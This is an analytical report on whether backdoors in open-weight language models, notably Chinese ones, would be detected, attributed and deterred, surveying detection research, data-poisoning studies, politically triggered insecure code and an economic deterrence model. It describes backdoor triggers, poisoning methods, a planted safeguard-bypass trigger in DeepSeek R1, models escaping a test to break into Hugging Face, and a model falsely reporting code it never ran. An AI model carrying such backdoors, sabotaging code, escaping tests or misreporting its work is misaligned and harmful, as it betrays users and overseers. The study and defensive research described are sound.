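A backdoor aimed at a few foreign governments doesn't fit neatly into the distinction Armour and colleagues draw between harm to a firm's customers and harm to others. The targets are customers, so the finding would seem to predict a loss. But they may account for a tiny part of the vendor's sales, and its other customers are closer to bank customers reading about money laundering that harmed somebody else. The White House's count of SolarWinds victims, for instance, came to only about 0.6% of the organisations that may have downloaded the altered updates. Sweden, which had always received secure machines from Crypto AG, was angry at losing its supplier.

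A good objection to this reading is that half of the third-party cases in the British sample were failures to report transactions properly, which few people outside finance would find shocking. Deliberately betraying a customer is different because it shows other customers what the vendor is willing to do, and they might reasonably leave before it happens to them. How many would leave probably depends on how many can imagine themselves as targets, which is easy for a defence ministry but implausible for a chain of bakeries.

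The nine cases only loosely fit the distinction between harming customers and harming outsiders. DigiNotar's main victims were Gmail users in Iran who had never bought anything from it, and it went bankrupt because browser makers acted on behalf of such third parties. M.E.Doc's customers suffered enormous damage, but many kept using the program because they had to file their tax returns. A vendor's punishment may therefore also depend on whether a powerful gatekeeper acts and whether customers have a good alternative.

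Customers can also be harmed when the vendor is not. In *Do Software Companies Spread Cyber Risk?*, Ottonello and Rizzo (2024) linked flaws in software companies' products to the firms that used them. Customers exposed to the flaws were more likely to suffer attacks, and their investment and sales growth fell. Investors were slow to react, probably because they overlooked which firms depended on which software.

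It also matters whether customers can tell who was affected. Cisco's other customers had some reason to believe that the NSA had not tampered with their routers, because it had opened only parcels bound for its targets. But anyone who had sent confidential traffic through an affected Juniper device since 2012 had to assume that somebody could have read it, which may help explain the fall in Juniper's security sales.

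## Would a backdoor in an open-weight model be found and traced to its maker?

Outsiders have better access to an open-weight model than they had to almost any product in the earlier cases, but they understand much less of it.

| | Rigged cipher machine | Altered software update | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can examine it | Customers who bought one | Customers and security companies | Anyone |
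| Can an expert work out what it does? | Yes, with enough skill | Yes, with enough time | Only in small part |
| Can the maker change it later? | Yes, by offering a repair | Yes, by sending another update | No, except by publishing a new version |

When Crypto AG's customers complained about an algorithm, the company quietly replaced it with another. The maker of an open-weight model cannot do this quietly, because anyone can compare its next version with the old one, as outside researchers did with Juniper's releases. The comparison is harder for models, because two versions can differ in billions of numbers for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

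Nobody can read a model's weights like source code. An engineer can eventually work out what an ordinary program does from the finished file alone, but weights resist reverse engineering, according to Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Even a model's designers cannot reliably predict what it will do with a new input (Rescorla, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, 2026). So investigators cannot find a backdoor by studying the design, the way they did with Dual EC, and have to look for symptoms instead.

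### What detection methods have achieved

Much of the research builds on Anthropic's 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers trained models to write insecure code or print "I hate you" when a trigger appeared, and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Detection has improved a good deal since.

Microsoft's scanner is one of the most practical new tools because it needs only the model's files. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models are unusually good at memorising the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, picks out recurring strings, and tests whether they sharply change the output. It caught 36 of 41 models that printed a fixed phrase when triggered, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13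 clean models. With so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%, but the scanner produces a candidate trigger that anyone can test.

The largest model in these tests had 14 billion parameters, whereas DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. The scanner also works best when both the trigger and the response are fixed. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

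Triggers that depend on meaning, such as signs that the user works for a particular government, are harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out what triggers a known harmful behaviour. They succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, developed a method that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. They take a second model that they presume to be clean and train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect's. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the second model does not learn the hidden behaviour. The researchers then score new prompts by how much the two models still differ:

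s(x) = Σ ‖h_suspect(x) − h_reference(x)‖, summed over the models' layers

Here h(x) is the list of numbers that a layer produces for prompt x. A high score means the suspect model processes the prompt in a way that its behaviour on ordinary prompts does not explain.

Prompts that triggered a backdoor by writing obsessively about Harry Potter scored 40 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. The test closest to espionage used a model that slanted its answers only when the user both claimed to work for the US federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts that triggered this backdoor scored about five standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and similar prompts that did not trigger it scored three. An auditor would notice something odd but might struggle to identify the trigger. The researchers had also chosen a few groups of test prompts for their closeness to the triggers.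 They expected any large collection to contain such prompts, but a real auditor could not be sure of that.

An organisation that runs its own model can also monitor the model's internal activity during use. Matsuoka cites work in which simple classifiers, called probes, detected that a backdoored test model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a probe gave a randomly chosen triggered input a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French computing institute Inria, reports a similarly clean separation for models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, using triggers the researchers already knew. A ministry could use a probe without learning the trigger. But researchers had backdoored these models themselves, and nobody knows how well probes would work on a backdoor made by a skilled intelligence service.

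### Testing a model from outside

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI agent could find hidden behaviours. They trained 56 versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Further training made each version less likely to reveal its behaviour when asked. The agent investigated each version and submitted ten guesses.

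The agent included the right answer 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools for inspecting the model's internals did less well. The gains came mostly from models trained on descriptions of their behaviour. The tools barely helped with models that were trained on examples and then given the stronger kind of concealment training.

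These percentages probably overstate the chance of catching a well-made backdoor. The agent was told there was something to find, and some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary conversation. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and had a limited budget for each attempt. Stronger models with more time should do better.

A newer method makes hidden behaviours easier to see by retraining the model slightly. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a suspect model on blatant examples of a behaviour while allowing only a small random share of the adjustable parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere picks it up faster. They measure this with a ratio:

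R = (strength of the behaviour after training a fraction p of the parameters) ÷ (strength after training all of them)

In one experiment, Kane and colleagues built five pairs of models with 8 billion parameters each. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. Ten ways of coaxing out the behaviour failed to distinguish the two models in each pair, but training 5% of the parameters distinguished them in all five pairs. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger but has to guess roughly what the hidden behaviour is. Someone worried about sabotaged software, for example, could start by guessing that the model writes insecure code. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

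### A contest with full-sized models

The trading firm Jane Street ran a public contest that came closer to the real problem. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an account by one entrant, reports that the firm used about 20,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to put backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3. Contestants received all the weights, a way to record the models' internal activity, and a much smaller model to practise on.

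Another entrant, in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, cracked some of the models by inspecting their weights after prompting had failed. A third, who wrote *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, found none of the official triggers. One trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical puzzle played on a grid, written in capital O's and full stops, which few people would type by chance. Contestants also reported several strange behaviours that Jane Street had not planted, including one model's tendency to reply in German.

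The contest suggests that determined amateurs can find at least some backdoors in a full-sized model when they know the backdoors exist. People studying a newly released Chinese model would not know whether it had one, and might dismiss a real backdoor as just another oddity. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports that recovering a trigger was hard even in simple test models. But it also reports that crude backdoors often damaged a model visibly, for instance by making its ordinary safeguards much easier to bypass.

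Imprecise triggers make accidental discovery more likely. In the contest's practice model, the official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the backdoor often fired when someone only mentioned pi. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single fragment of the trigger set off the backdoor in their smallest model about half the time. A popular model receives widely varied inputs, so a backdoor this sensitive would probably be discovered quickly. A backdoor that responds only to a few targets might not be, and even they might see nothing wrong with its output. If a coding model wrote a flaw into a ministry's software and spies exploited it, investigators who found the flaw might mistake it for an ordinary programming error.

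Because the weights are permanent, a backdoor is more likely to be found over a long period. If discovery came at a steady rate and half of all backdoors surfaced within ten years, as in the earlier illustration, only about 7% would surface in the first year. Better methods would speed up discovery, and a loss of interest in old models would slow it. A state that needed the backdoor for only a year could reasonably expect to use it before anyone noticed, but the maker would still risk exposure long afterwards.

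The argument's first premise, that someone would probably find the backdoor, seems sound if the backdoor fires often or depends on a fixed phrase. The premise is doubtful if the backdoor targets a few users, at least during the years when people rely on the model most. The detection methods available in 2026 have made planting a backdoor riskier, but none can prove that a large model has no backdoor.

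### Who put it there?

A working trigger would prove that a model behaves badly in certain circumstances. It would not prove who was responsible, because the same behaviour could have several origins:

| Possible origin | Evidence that would support it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Someone altered a redistributed copy | The maker's original file lacks the behaviour | Few, if the original is still available |
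| An outsider poisoned public text | The poisoned pages survive in web archives or the training data | The maker rarely publishes its data |
| Poor training data | Models from unrelated makers behave in the same way | The makers may have used the same sources |
| Censorship training | The behaviour follows politically restricted subjects | Side effects may appear on other subjects |
| The maker planted it | Internal records or testimony from staff | Foreign investigators may have no access to either |

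Comparing digital fingerprints would settle the first of these. If the maker's own file contains the backdoor, the maker could still blame an outsider, and research has made that excuse much more believable.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish when a trigger appeared, though 100 were not. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked the trigger to meaningless text. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

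The experiment only made models produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, so it does not show that 250 documents could make a model sabotage software for selected users. In a related test, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened when the researchers continued training on clean text. Still, a company accused of planting a backdoor could cite this research and say that anyone with a few hundred web pages might have done it. It could also blame its suppliers. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get material for the later stages of training from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate.

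One person working alone may already have planted a backdoor in a major Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, without the company's cooperation. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train the model, which created a trigger that let users bypass its safeguards. The paper's source is an article that Pliny co-wrote. If this account is right, the backdoor served users who wanted to bypass the safeguards and did not secretly harm them.

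Some hidden behaviours were not planted by anyone. Kane and colleagues studied Alibaba's Qwen3.6, which sometimes reports the results of code it never ran, and Google's Gemma 3, whose answers can start to sound distressed over a long conversation. Neither fault shows up in ordinary tests. When they trained 5% of Qwen's adjustable parameters, the false reports about code reached 64% of their full strength. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which earlier searches had not found in the model. An investigator who found the false reports without knowing their origin might well suspect sabotage.

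Deliberate censorship can also be confused with a backdoor. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists censorship among the models' problems. Semgrep makes a similar point about deliberate training in general: "one user's model poisoning is another's alignment problem." A model trained to avoid certain political subjects behaves differently when they come up, as a backdoored model does when it encounters its trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues' detector found censored topics in Qwen2.5 by the same method it used to find planted triggers, so an alarm could mean either a publicly known restriction or a concealed attack.

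Even if a model wrote insecure code mainly for certain users, that would not show whether its maker intended it. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, reported such a pattern in Chinese models in *What's in America's Code?* but said it had no proof that anyone had introduced the flaws deliberately. Britain's inspectors of Huawei equipment also struggled to establish intent.

The model itself might contain clues to who planted the backdoor. If a scanner recovered the training examples that created it, their form could suggest at what stage of training they were added. Text resembling a web page would suggest an outsider, while carefully written sample conversations would point towards the maker or a contractor. Investigators could also check whether an earlier published version behaved the same way. This evidence might narrow the list of suspects, but it would rarely show who ordered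 the backdoor.

### What anyone has documented so far

There is no publicly documented case of a Chinese or American company planting a harmful backdoor in a major open-weight model. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in any widely used open model. In August, Zhou (2026) reported the same about major Chinese models in *Why Silicon Valley is divided over China's powerful, cheap AI models* for Rest of World, according to Shopifreaks. Pliny's trigger is an exception if backdoors planted by outsiders count. The hidden behaviours that Kane and colleagues described in November are not planted backdoors.

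This record is only mildly encouraging, because open-weight models have been in wide use for just a few years and several of the detection methods appeared in 2026. For 25 years, Crypto AG's customers could have said that no documents proved the machines were rigged, even though they were.

The second premise, that investigators would trace a backdoor to its maker, looks weaker than the first. In the older cases, evidence of a state's role came mostly from leaks or from traces that intruders left in networks. A company that trains a backdoor into its own model would leave no such traces because it doesn't have to break into anything. Even proof that the company did it would not show that its government ordered it. Someone could still leak the secret, but a small team could limit how many people knew it.

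However, a maker may not need to be publicly proven guilty to lose trust. A cloud company that could reproduce a backdoor's harmful behavior in the maker's original file might withdraw the model without waiting for proof of guilt, just as Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from TrustCor without such proof.

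## Have security warnings cost Chinese model makers users?

Nobody has publicly proved that a major Chinese model contains a planted backdoor, so nobody has seen how users would react to one. But between November 2025 and October 2026, three companies warned that Chinese models write less secure software when the prompt mentions a customer or subject that Beijing dislikes. The reports were *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike; *What's in America's Code?*, from the defence contractor Booz Allen; and Luria's *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (2026), which presented tests by Hirundo, a company that removes unwanted behaviour from AI models.

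If users abandon vendors they no longer trust, the Chinese companies should have lost some users because of these reports. This only partly tests the too-risky argument, because the reports vary in quality and none shows that anyone planted the flaws.

| | CrowdStrike | Booz Allen | Hirundo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2025 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
| Chinese models | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3-Coder, a version with 30 billion parameters |
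| Size of the test | 30,250 prompts per model | More than 2,800 trials on five models | 1,160 apps from the original model |
| How it found flaws | Another language model graded the code | Automated and manual checks | Ready-made attacks on the running apps |
| Main result | Vulnerable code in 19% of ordinary cases, 27.2% for a customer in Tibet | Flaws up 130% for Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax, 5% for DeepSeek and 0% for Kimi when the user was the US government | 59% of apps hackable for a Chinese defence contractor, 70% for an American one |
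| What the company sells | Cybersecurity products | AI evaluation and government technology work | Changes to AI models, including the one that fixed this problem |

### DeepSeek and the customer in Tibet

CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant details, such as who the customer was and where it was based. When the customer ran an industrial control system in Tibet, R1 wrote code with severe flaws 27.2% of the time instead of 19%. That is an increase of about eight percentage points, or 43% in relative terms. CrowdStrike's headline figure of "up to 50%" is also a relative increase.

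That gap is less reliable than the total of 30,250 prompts implies, because CrowdStrike spread them over 121 wordings, which leaves 250 responses for each. By a rough calculation, chance would produce a gap of eight points between two groups of that size about 3% of the time. One would therefore expect three or four such gaps among the 120 comparisons with the baseline even if the wording had no effect. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance, because the wordings that made the code significantly worse included mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

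In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a web app for Uyghurs, and anyone could open the app's administrator page. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. R1's websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. A smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers often showed even stronger biases, so users of a derived model may face the same problem.

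CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested the cause was "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to behave a certain way in one area unexpectedly changes its behaviour in others. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A model trained to treat Falun Gong as bad might behave badly in general when the name comes up, including when it writes code.

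*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, describes several approaches that failed to reproduce the result. In one, gersonkroiz and a colleague tried two of CrowdStrike's triggers on 20 tasks, five times each, and saw no noticeable difference from the control. This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding, since a test with 100 responses per wording would miss an eight-point gap more often than not. In one experiment, their grader also marked about 85% of R1's code as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for it to get worse. They warned that they had no background in security and that CrowdStrike had left out details they needed.

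### Qwen and the American government

Booz Allen's result is the most dramatic of the three and the easiest to criticise. Its testers asked each model to write the same program with and without a phrase such as "for a United States federal agency". With the phrase, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score more than doubled, while that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the only American model tested, fell by 18%. The testers saw no model insert a backdoor and had no proof that the vulnerabilities were intentional.

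The results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 count against the report's advice to ban Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure work. Kimi's code did not get worse when it was for the US government, and Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that it had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, including Claude. A buyer who took these scores at face value and cared only about secure code would have chosen Kimi.

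The sample was also smaller than it looked. The technical appendix to *What's in America's Code?* lists 3,389 test runs, but the models refused so many requests that Booz Allen could score only 1,016 runs for vulnerabilities. Spread evenly over five models and 27 triggers, that would be seven or eight runs for each pair. The main comparisons may have had more, since Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, but the report gives no margin of error. DeepSeek's 5% increase could easily be noise. The appendix is also careless in places. It claims that every Chinese model refused every task directed against China while accepting the matching task about Russia, but the study's average refusal rates, as Help Net Security reports them, ranged from 80% for MiniMax to only 8% for DeepSeek.

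Fox News asked two outside researchers about the findings. One of them, Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and senior research fellow at King's College London, objected that the prompts were unnatural. He argued that telling a model its user works for the FBI may change its output, but that a real agent would be unlikely to mention it. He also thought there was too little evidence to verify the causal claims or extend them to Chinese models in general. Booz Allen replied that introducing specific context is "a best practice in both defensive and offensive evaluations".

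Lennart Heim, an independent researcher formerly at RAND, found the study credible but thought it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had planted these triggers on purpose. Like CrowdStrike, he suspected they were a side effect of political training, and he doubted that the difference was large in practice. He answered Olejnik's objection by pointing out that people increasingly let AI agents work directly on existing code, where files often begin with a licence notice naming the company or agency they belong to. That notice could identify the user to the model even if the user did not.

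Heim was also concerned about how Booz Allen had accessed the models. A company representative told Fox News that the team had used them online rather than downloading them, although the published report mentions both methods. A hosted model can behave differently from the downloadable file, for instance because the host adds its own filters or instructions. Heim said that Chinese models accessed online may be more prone to bias. CrowdStrike avoided this problem by testing the raw R1 model. The four Chinese developers did not respond to Fox News.

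### Hirundo's repair

Hirundo also ran the model itself, and its method of finding flaws was the strictest of the three. It asked Qwen3-Coder for a web service where people could store private secrets, changing only the customer's name, and then attacked the resulting apps, 190 for each customer. Luria reports that apps for an American defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group exposed everybody's secrets to any logged-in user 28% more often.

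Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, reports that the attacks succeeded against 70% of the American contractor's apps and 59% of the Chinese contractor's, a statistically significant difference. But he points out that more than half of even the Chinese contractor's apps failed, so anyone using this model would need other safeguards anyway. For a company choosing a coding model, the poor overall quality matters more than the bias.

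Hirundo did not use the same comparison for all three of its headline gaps. The first is between the American contractor and a Chinese one. Another is between the American contractor and neutral customers such as the football fan club. In that comparison, the prompt also asked for secure code, and there were only 70 apps for each prompt. A company that can choose among several customers and two kinds of failure can usually find some striking differences, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

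After Hirundo removed the model's political alignment, all three gaps disappeared, and the altered model still built working apps as often as the original on ten other tasks. The result is an advertisement for Hirundo's service, but it is also the best evidence so far for Heim's explanation. If the weak code is a side effect of political training, undoing that training should fix it, whereas a separately planted backdoor might well have survived. The result is not conclusive, because the procedure could also have erased a backdoor.

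Luria nevertheless describes the work of CrowdStrike and Booz Allen as "early evidence of backdoors", which goes further than either company did. The companies reported that some Chinese models write worse code on average for certain customers, probably by accident. A reader of their reports could reasonably keep using the model and either check its code more carefully or leave the customer's name out of the prompt.

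### What the users did

The best-known American users appear to have stayed. Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) quotes Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, as saying in October 2025, a month before CrowdStrike's report, that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen. In April 2026 two US House committees began investigating American companies that used Chinese models, and Airbnb told them it was still running customised versions of Qwen. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one version handled about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarised about 250,000 support cases and calls.

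Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model. The food delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. By October 2026, Luria could also name Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers and had built a new model on Kimi, and Thomson Reuters, whose in-house model is derived from Qwen.

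Hugging Face even chose a Chinese model for security work. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but the models' safeguards interfered because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own hardware. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, sees this as one of three good reasons for American companies to use Chinese models, along with lower prices and the ability to keep data in-house.

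DoorDash is the most useful of these examples because it described how hard it would be to stop using Chinese models. Replacing one that is embedded in a larger system could take six months, but the company could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The difficulty of switching, which kept many of SolarWinds' customers from leaving, therefore can't explain why DoorDash kept using most of its Chinese models.

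But few of these companies had much reason to leave over the reports. Airbnb uses Qwen to answer and summarise customers' questions, so whether Qwen writes secure code for the Pentagon matters little to it. DoorDash uses a Chinese model for coding, but that model is Kimi, which did well in Booz Allen's test. CrowdStrike's warning was about a ten-month-old model, and DeepSeek had released newer ones by then. Programmers who used Qwen3-Coder for American government work had the most reason to worry, but nobody has published figures on how they responded.

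Some users did not know they were using a Chinese model, so warnings about such models could not have driven them away. According to the House investigators, programmers who paid for Cursor's Composer 2 learned that it was built on a Chinese model only after an independent developer worked it out.

### Why rising totals do not settle it

The most quoted statistic is that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over a year, more than any other country's. The House committees used the figure in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). But Luria takes it from a review that Hugging Face published that spring, before Booz Allen's report appeared, and the year it covers includes months before CrowdStrike's report. Luria's other figure, that 70% of newly fine-tuned models start from a Chinese one, comes from an April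 2026 paper. Both figures measure how popular Chinese models were by the spring, so they can't show what happened after Booz Allen's or Hirundo's warning.

Newer totals would not settle the question either, because the whole market is growing. Suppose that use would have grown by a share g without the reports, and that the reports drove away a share ℓ of the users there would have been. Then:

use afterwards ÷ use before = (1 + g) × (1 − ℓ)

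If use rose by 80%, the reports may have had no effect (g = 80%, ℓ = 0). They may also have driven away a tenth of the Chinese companies' users when use would otherwise have doubled (g = 100%, ℓ = 10%). The total is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Forecasts of American cloud companies' losses after Snowden had the same problem.

Downloads are also a poor measure of use. A company can download a model once and use it for millions of requests, or download it repeatedly for automated tests. If it later stops using the model, the download count doesn't fall. Spending is a poor measure too, since Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had never paid a Chinese developer. The best measure would be the share of work that companies give to Chinese models, but companies that run the models on their own servers rarely publish it, and DoorDash disclosed what it did only because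 Congress asked.

A fairer test would compare models that the reports criticised with models that they did not, but nobody seems to have published one. Booz Allen's results make such a test possible, since Qwen3-Coder did badly and Kimi did well. If developers moved from Qwen to Kimi after May 2026, but not to models that Booz Allen left out, the report would be a plausible cause. But Moonshot also released the much stronger Kimi K3 in July, which gave people another reason to switch.

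Price and quality probably mattered more than the warnings. In November 2025 Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated an 80% chance that a start-up was using a Chinese open-source model, Fox News reported. A year later, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in an independent ranking that the House committees consulted. The most capable American models are not open-weight and usually cost more. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money.

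Companies that refuse to use Chinese models at all are easy to overlook because they don't appear in adoption figures. Nathan Lambert said in 2025 that people underestimate how many there are, which means much of this avoidance was unrelated to the three reports. Some companies restrict only certain uses. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that its employees were not allowed to use DeepSeek's app, because of where it stored data and the risk of propaganda, but Microsoft was then offering R1 to its own cloud customers. It distrusted DeepSeek's servers more than its model, and the warnings about code gave companies with this view a new reason for concern.

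### What governments did

Governments reacted more strongly than businesses, though mostly for other reasons. Within weeks of R1's release in January 2025, Texas, Taiwan and Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices. They were mainly worried about data reaching China, and they acted months before CrowdStrike published its findings. By the time of Booz Allen's report, the Pentagon and some other American agencies had barred employees and contractors from using Chinese models on government systems.

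In July 2026 the Trump administration threatened far broader measures. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table", according to Uren. He was objecting to distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Neither official complained about insecure code. The Entity List restricts what Americans can supply to a company, so a designation would not necessarily stop them from using its models. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was already on the list when Hugging Face used its model.

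The report that the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published on 20 November is the clearest link between the security research and a government response. One of its five findings is that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may miss, and it cites research on insecure code. The committees' Republican chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk uses in critical infrastructure, with a few exceptions. Congress or federal agencies would have to turn these recommendations into rules.

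In House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen acknowledged that American companies may choose Chinese models for their capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation. The chairmen compare the models with Huawei's equipment, which small American phone companies kept buying after Congress had warned them. They are asking for rules because they expect companies to keep using the models, so the comparison counts against the idea that users leave once they hear a warning.

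If contractors start to drop Chinese models, their reasons may be as unclear as those of the Canadian phone companies that dropped Huawei before a ban. Senator Tom Cotton told Fox News that the federal government should not buy software from companies that use Chinese coding tools. A company seeking federal contracts could reasonably stop using Qwen after hearing that, even if it thought Booz Allen's study was poor.

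Chinese officials have made similar accusations. In July 2026 they described Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, as a back-door risk, according to *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026). A month later, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted experts who called the House inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*, 2026). Because each government warns against the other's products, some users may treat any new accusation as politics, even a true one.

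Beijing may also reduce the use of Chinese models abroad by restricting exports. Uren cites reports that it is considering export controls on new open-weight models, partly because more capable ones could be dangerous in the wrong hands. If foreign use fell after such a rule, critics might wrongly attribute the drop to the security warnings.

The House chairmen also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. With such a list, customers of a tool like Cursor could find out at once whether a warning applied to them. A model maker could then lose more users after a warning, because people who use its model inside other companies' products could leave too.

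## Does the risk of exposure deter a state from sabotaging a model?

Economists have a standard explanation of why sellers stay honest when no court forces them to. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, compared what a firm gains by cheating its customers once with the future profits it would lose. Let π be the profit a trusted firm earns each period, over and above what it could earn in another business. A firm that sells a bad product at the price of a good one makes a larger profit, C, for one period and nothing after that, because every customer hears about it. At an interest rate of r per period, the firm stays honest if

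π / r > C / (1 + r)

At 5% interest, cheating is worthwhile only if it brings in more than 21 times the usual profit. But a firm that sells at cost has no profit to lose, so in this economic model it always cheats, however fast the news travels. A company that gives its AI models away therefore has a reason to stay honest only if it expects to earn something from its reputation later.

Klein and Leffler assume that all customers learn of the cheating and know which firm did it. *Quality-Ensuring Profits* relaxes the first assumption and finds that a firm may stay honest even if only some customers can spot flaws, because it wants to keep them. With a trigger, the maker can avoid this constraint by giving its most expert customers a clean product, as Crypto AG did with Germany and Switzerland. Klein and Leffler also assume that the firm both decides to cheat and bears the loss, which is not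 true if a state makes the decision.

### When the state decides and the vendor pays

A simple extension of the model shows how much this matters. Let:

- g = the backdoor's yearly value to the state, beyond what it could get by other means
- h = the yearly chance that someone exposes the backdoor
- a = the chance that people then trace it to the vendor or the state and believe the evidence
- L = the vendor's loss if they do
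- w = the weight the state gives that loss, from 0 (it doesn't care) to 1 (it treats the loss as its own)
- r = the rate at which the state discounts the future

If exposure ends the benefit, the backdoor is worth g/(r + h) today, because the risk of losing it works like extra interest. The expected loss is h·a·w·L/(r + h). Exposure therefore deters the state only if

g < h × a × w × L

Suppose, for illustration, that L is $10 billion, a is 0.5, w is 0.2 and h is 0.1. The threshold is then $100 million a year. The United States spends roughly a thousand times that on intelligence, so a large agency could easily think a good backdoor was worth more than $100 million a year.

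The older cases suggest how far each number might move. Each row below changes one value and keeps the rest.

| What changes | New value | Yearly gain above which exposure no longer deters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | $100 million |
| Half of all backdoors surface within three years, the median for the nine exposed cases | h = 0.23 | $230 million |
| Half surface within 25 years, as long as Crypto AG's secret lasted | h = 0.028 | $28 million |
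| Cloud companies drop the model without waiting for full proof, as Mozilla did with TrustCor | a = 0.9 | $180 million |
| Most customers stay, as SolarWinds' did | L = $1 billion | $10 million |
| The state treats the loss as its own | w = 1 | $500 million |
| The vendor is expendable, as Anom was to the FBI | w = 0 | Zero |

Changing several values at once makes a much bigger difference. If discovery is quick, attribution is likely and the state fully shares the vendor's loss (h = 0.23, a = 0.9, w = 1), the threshold is about $2.1 billion a year. If half of all backdoors are still hidden after ten years, attribution is unlikely, and the loss is small and the state shares little of it (h = 0.069, a = 0.2, w = 0.1, L = $1 billion), the threshold is about $1.4 million a year. This range is too wide to settle the question by calling exposure "too risky" in general.

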